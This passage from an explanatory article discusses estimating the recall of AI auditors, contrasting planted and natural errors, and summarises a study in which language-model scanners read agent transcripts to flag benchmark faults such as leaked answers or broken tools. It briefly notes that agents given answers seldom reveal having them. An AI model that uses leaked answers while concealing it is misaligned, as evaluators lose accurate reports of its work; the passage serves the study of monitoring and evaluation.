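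Litvak points out that the method fails for error types that no system catches, because the count and the detection rate are both zero, and zero divided by zero could be any number. This is a practical problem because every system missed the same seven omissions in Litvak's benchmark.

Unequal difficulty can also make predicted recall rise as true recall falls. If auditor A finds only 10 of the 70 natural omissions, the formula estimates that there are 33 omissions. The estimated total is then 63 errors instead of 100. Since the auditor has found 37 errors, its predicted recall is 58%, but its true recall is 37%. Finding fewer natural omissions lowers the estimated number of omissions, which raises predicted recall.

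False alarms also inflate the estimate, because the same multiplier applies to them. Three false alarms in an error type with 10% recall would add 30 errors that do not exist, so an expert would still have to check every finding. Estimating detection rates also takes more planted errors than most benchmarks have. Litvak spread 100 errors over 62 categories, an average of fewer than two per category, which is far too few to estimate a rate for each.

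### What fifty natural errors can show

A small sample of natural errors measures recall in practice without assumptions about difficulty or a list of real frequencies. If an auditor finds a share r of n natural errors, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

When recall is 50%, the interval around it is about ±14 points with 50 errors, ±10 with 100 and ±5 with 400. Fifty errors are too few to separate two auditors five points apart, but enough to show that a benchmark score is seriously misleading. For example, if an auditor finds 78% of planted errors but only 24 of 50 natural ones, the interval for its recall on natural errors is about 34% to 62%, well below 78%.

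The errors have to come from a search that does not depend on the auditor, and preferably not from a list of past corrections, which favours easy errors. Reading records at random avoids this bias but takes longer. If one record in ten contains an error and readers notice every error, they need to read about 500 records to find 50 errors.

### Planted errors for development, natural errors for the test

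Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used planted errors to develop AI auditors and natural errors to evaluate them. Their auditors, called scanners, are language models instructed to read transcripts of AI agents taking tests and flag faults in the tests, such as giving away the answer or failing an agent because a tool is broken. Such faults were rare in the first transcripts they collected, so the researchers created more by altering the tests, and used them to improve the scanners' instructions. They then measured performance only on transcripts from unmodified tests.

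The artificial faults would have made a poor final test of the scanners. The researchers gave some agents the correct solution, but the agents often did the task honestly anyway, so the scanners had little to find. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answer, the scanners nearly always flagged the transcript, but real agents seldom say so.

To measure recall, Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed natural faults of each kind. If one transcript in ten had a given fault, they would have had to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many, so they read similar numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts and weighted the results. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and people read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. They find 30 faults in the flagged transcripts and one in the unflagged. Each flagged transcript they read represents two, and each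 unflagged one represents 18, so the scanner has caught about 60 faults and missed about 18. Its estimated recall is 77%. If the readers had found two faults in the unflagged transcripts, the estimate would be 63%.

The study's own results were similarly uncertain. Its readers confirmed only ten tool failures, and the GPT-5.4 scanner had flagged nine of them. After weighting, the scanner's estimated recall was 74% (95% confidence interval: 42% to 100%). The readers could also see the scanners' verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

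A ranking based on natural errors can change too. On the development tests, the scanner running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified tasks with guessable answers better than the one running on GPT-5.4, with an F1 of 0.78 against 0.69. On the final tests, the GPT-5.4 scanner led by 0.74 to 0.54. The two sets contained only 10 and 19 confirmed cases, so chance may explain the reversal.
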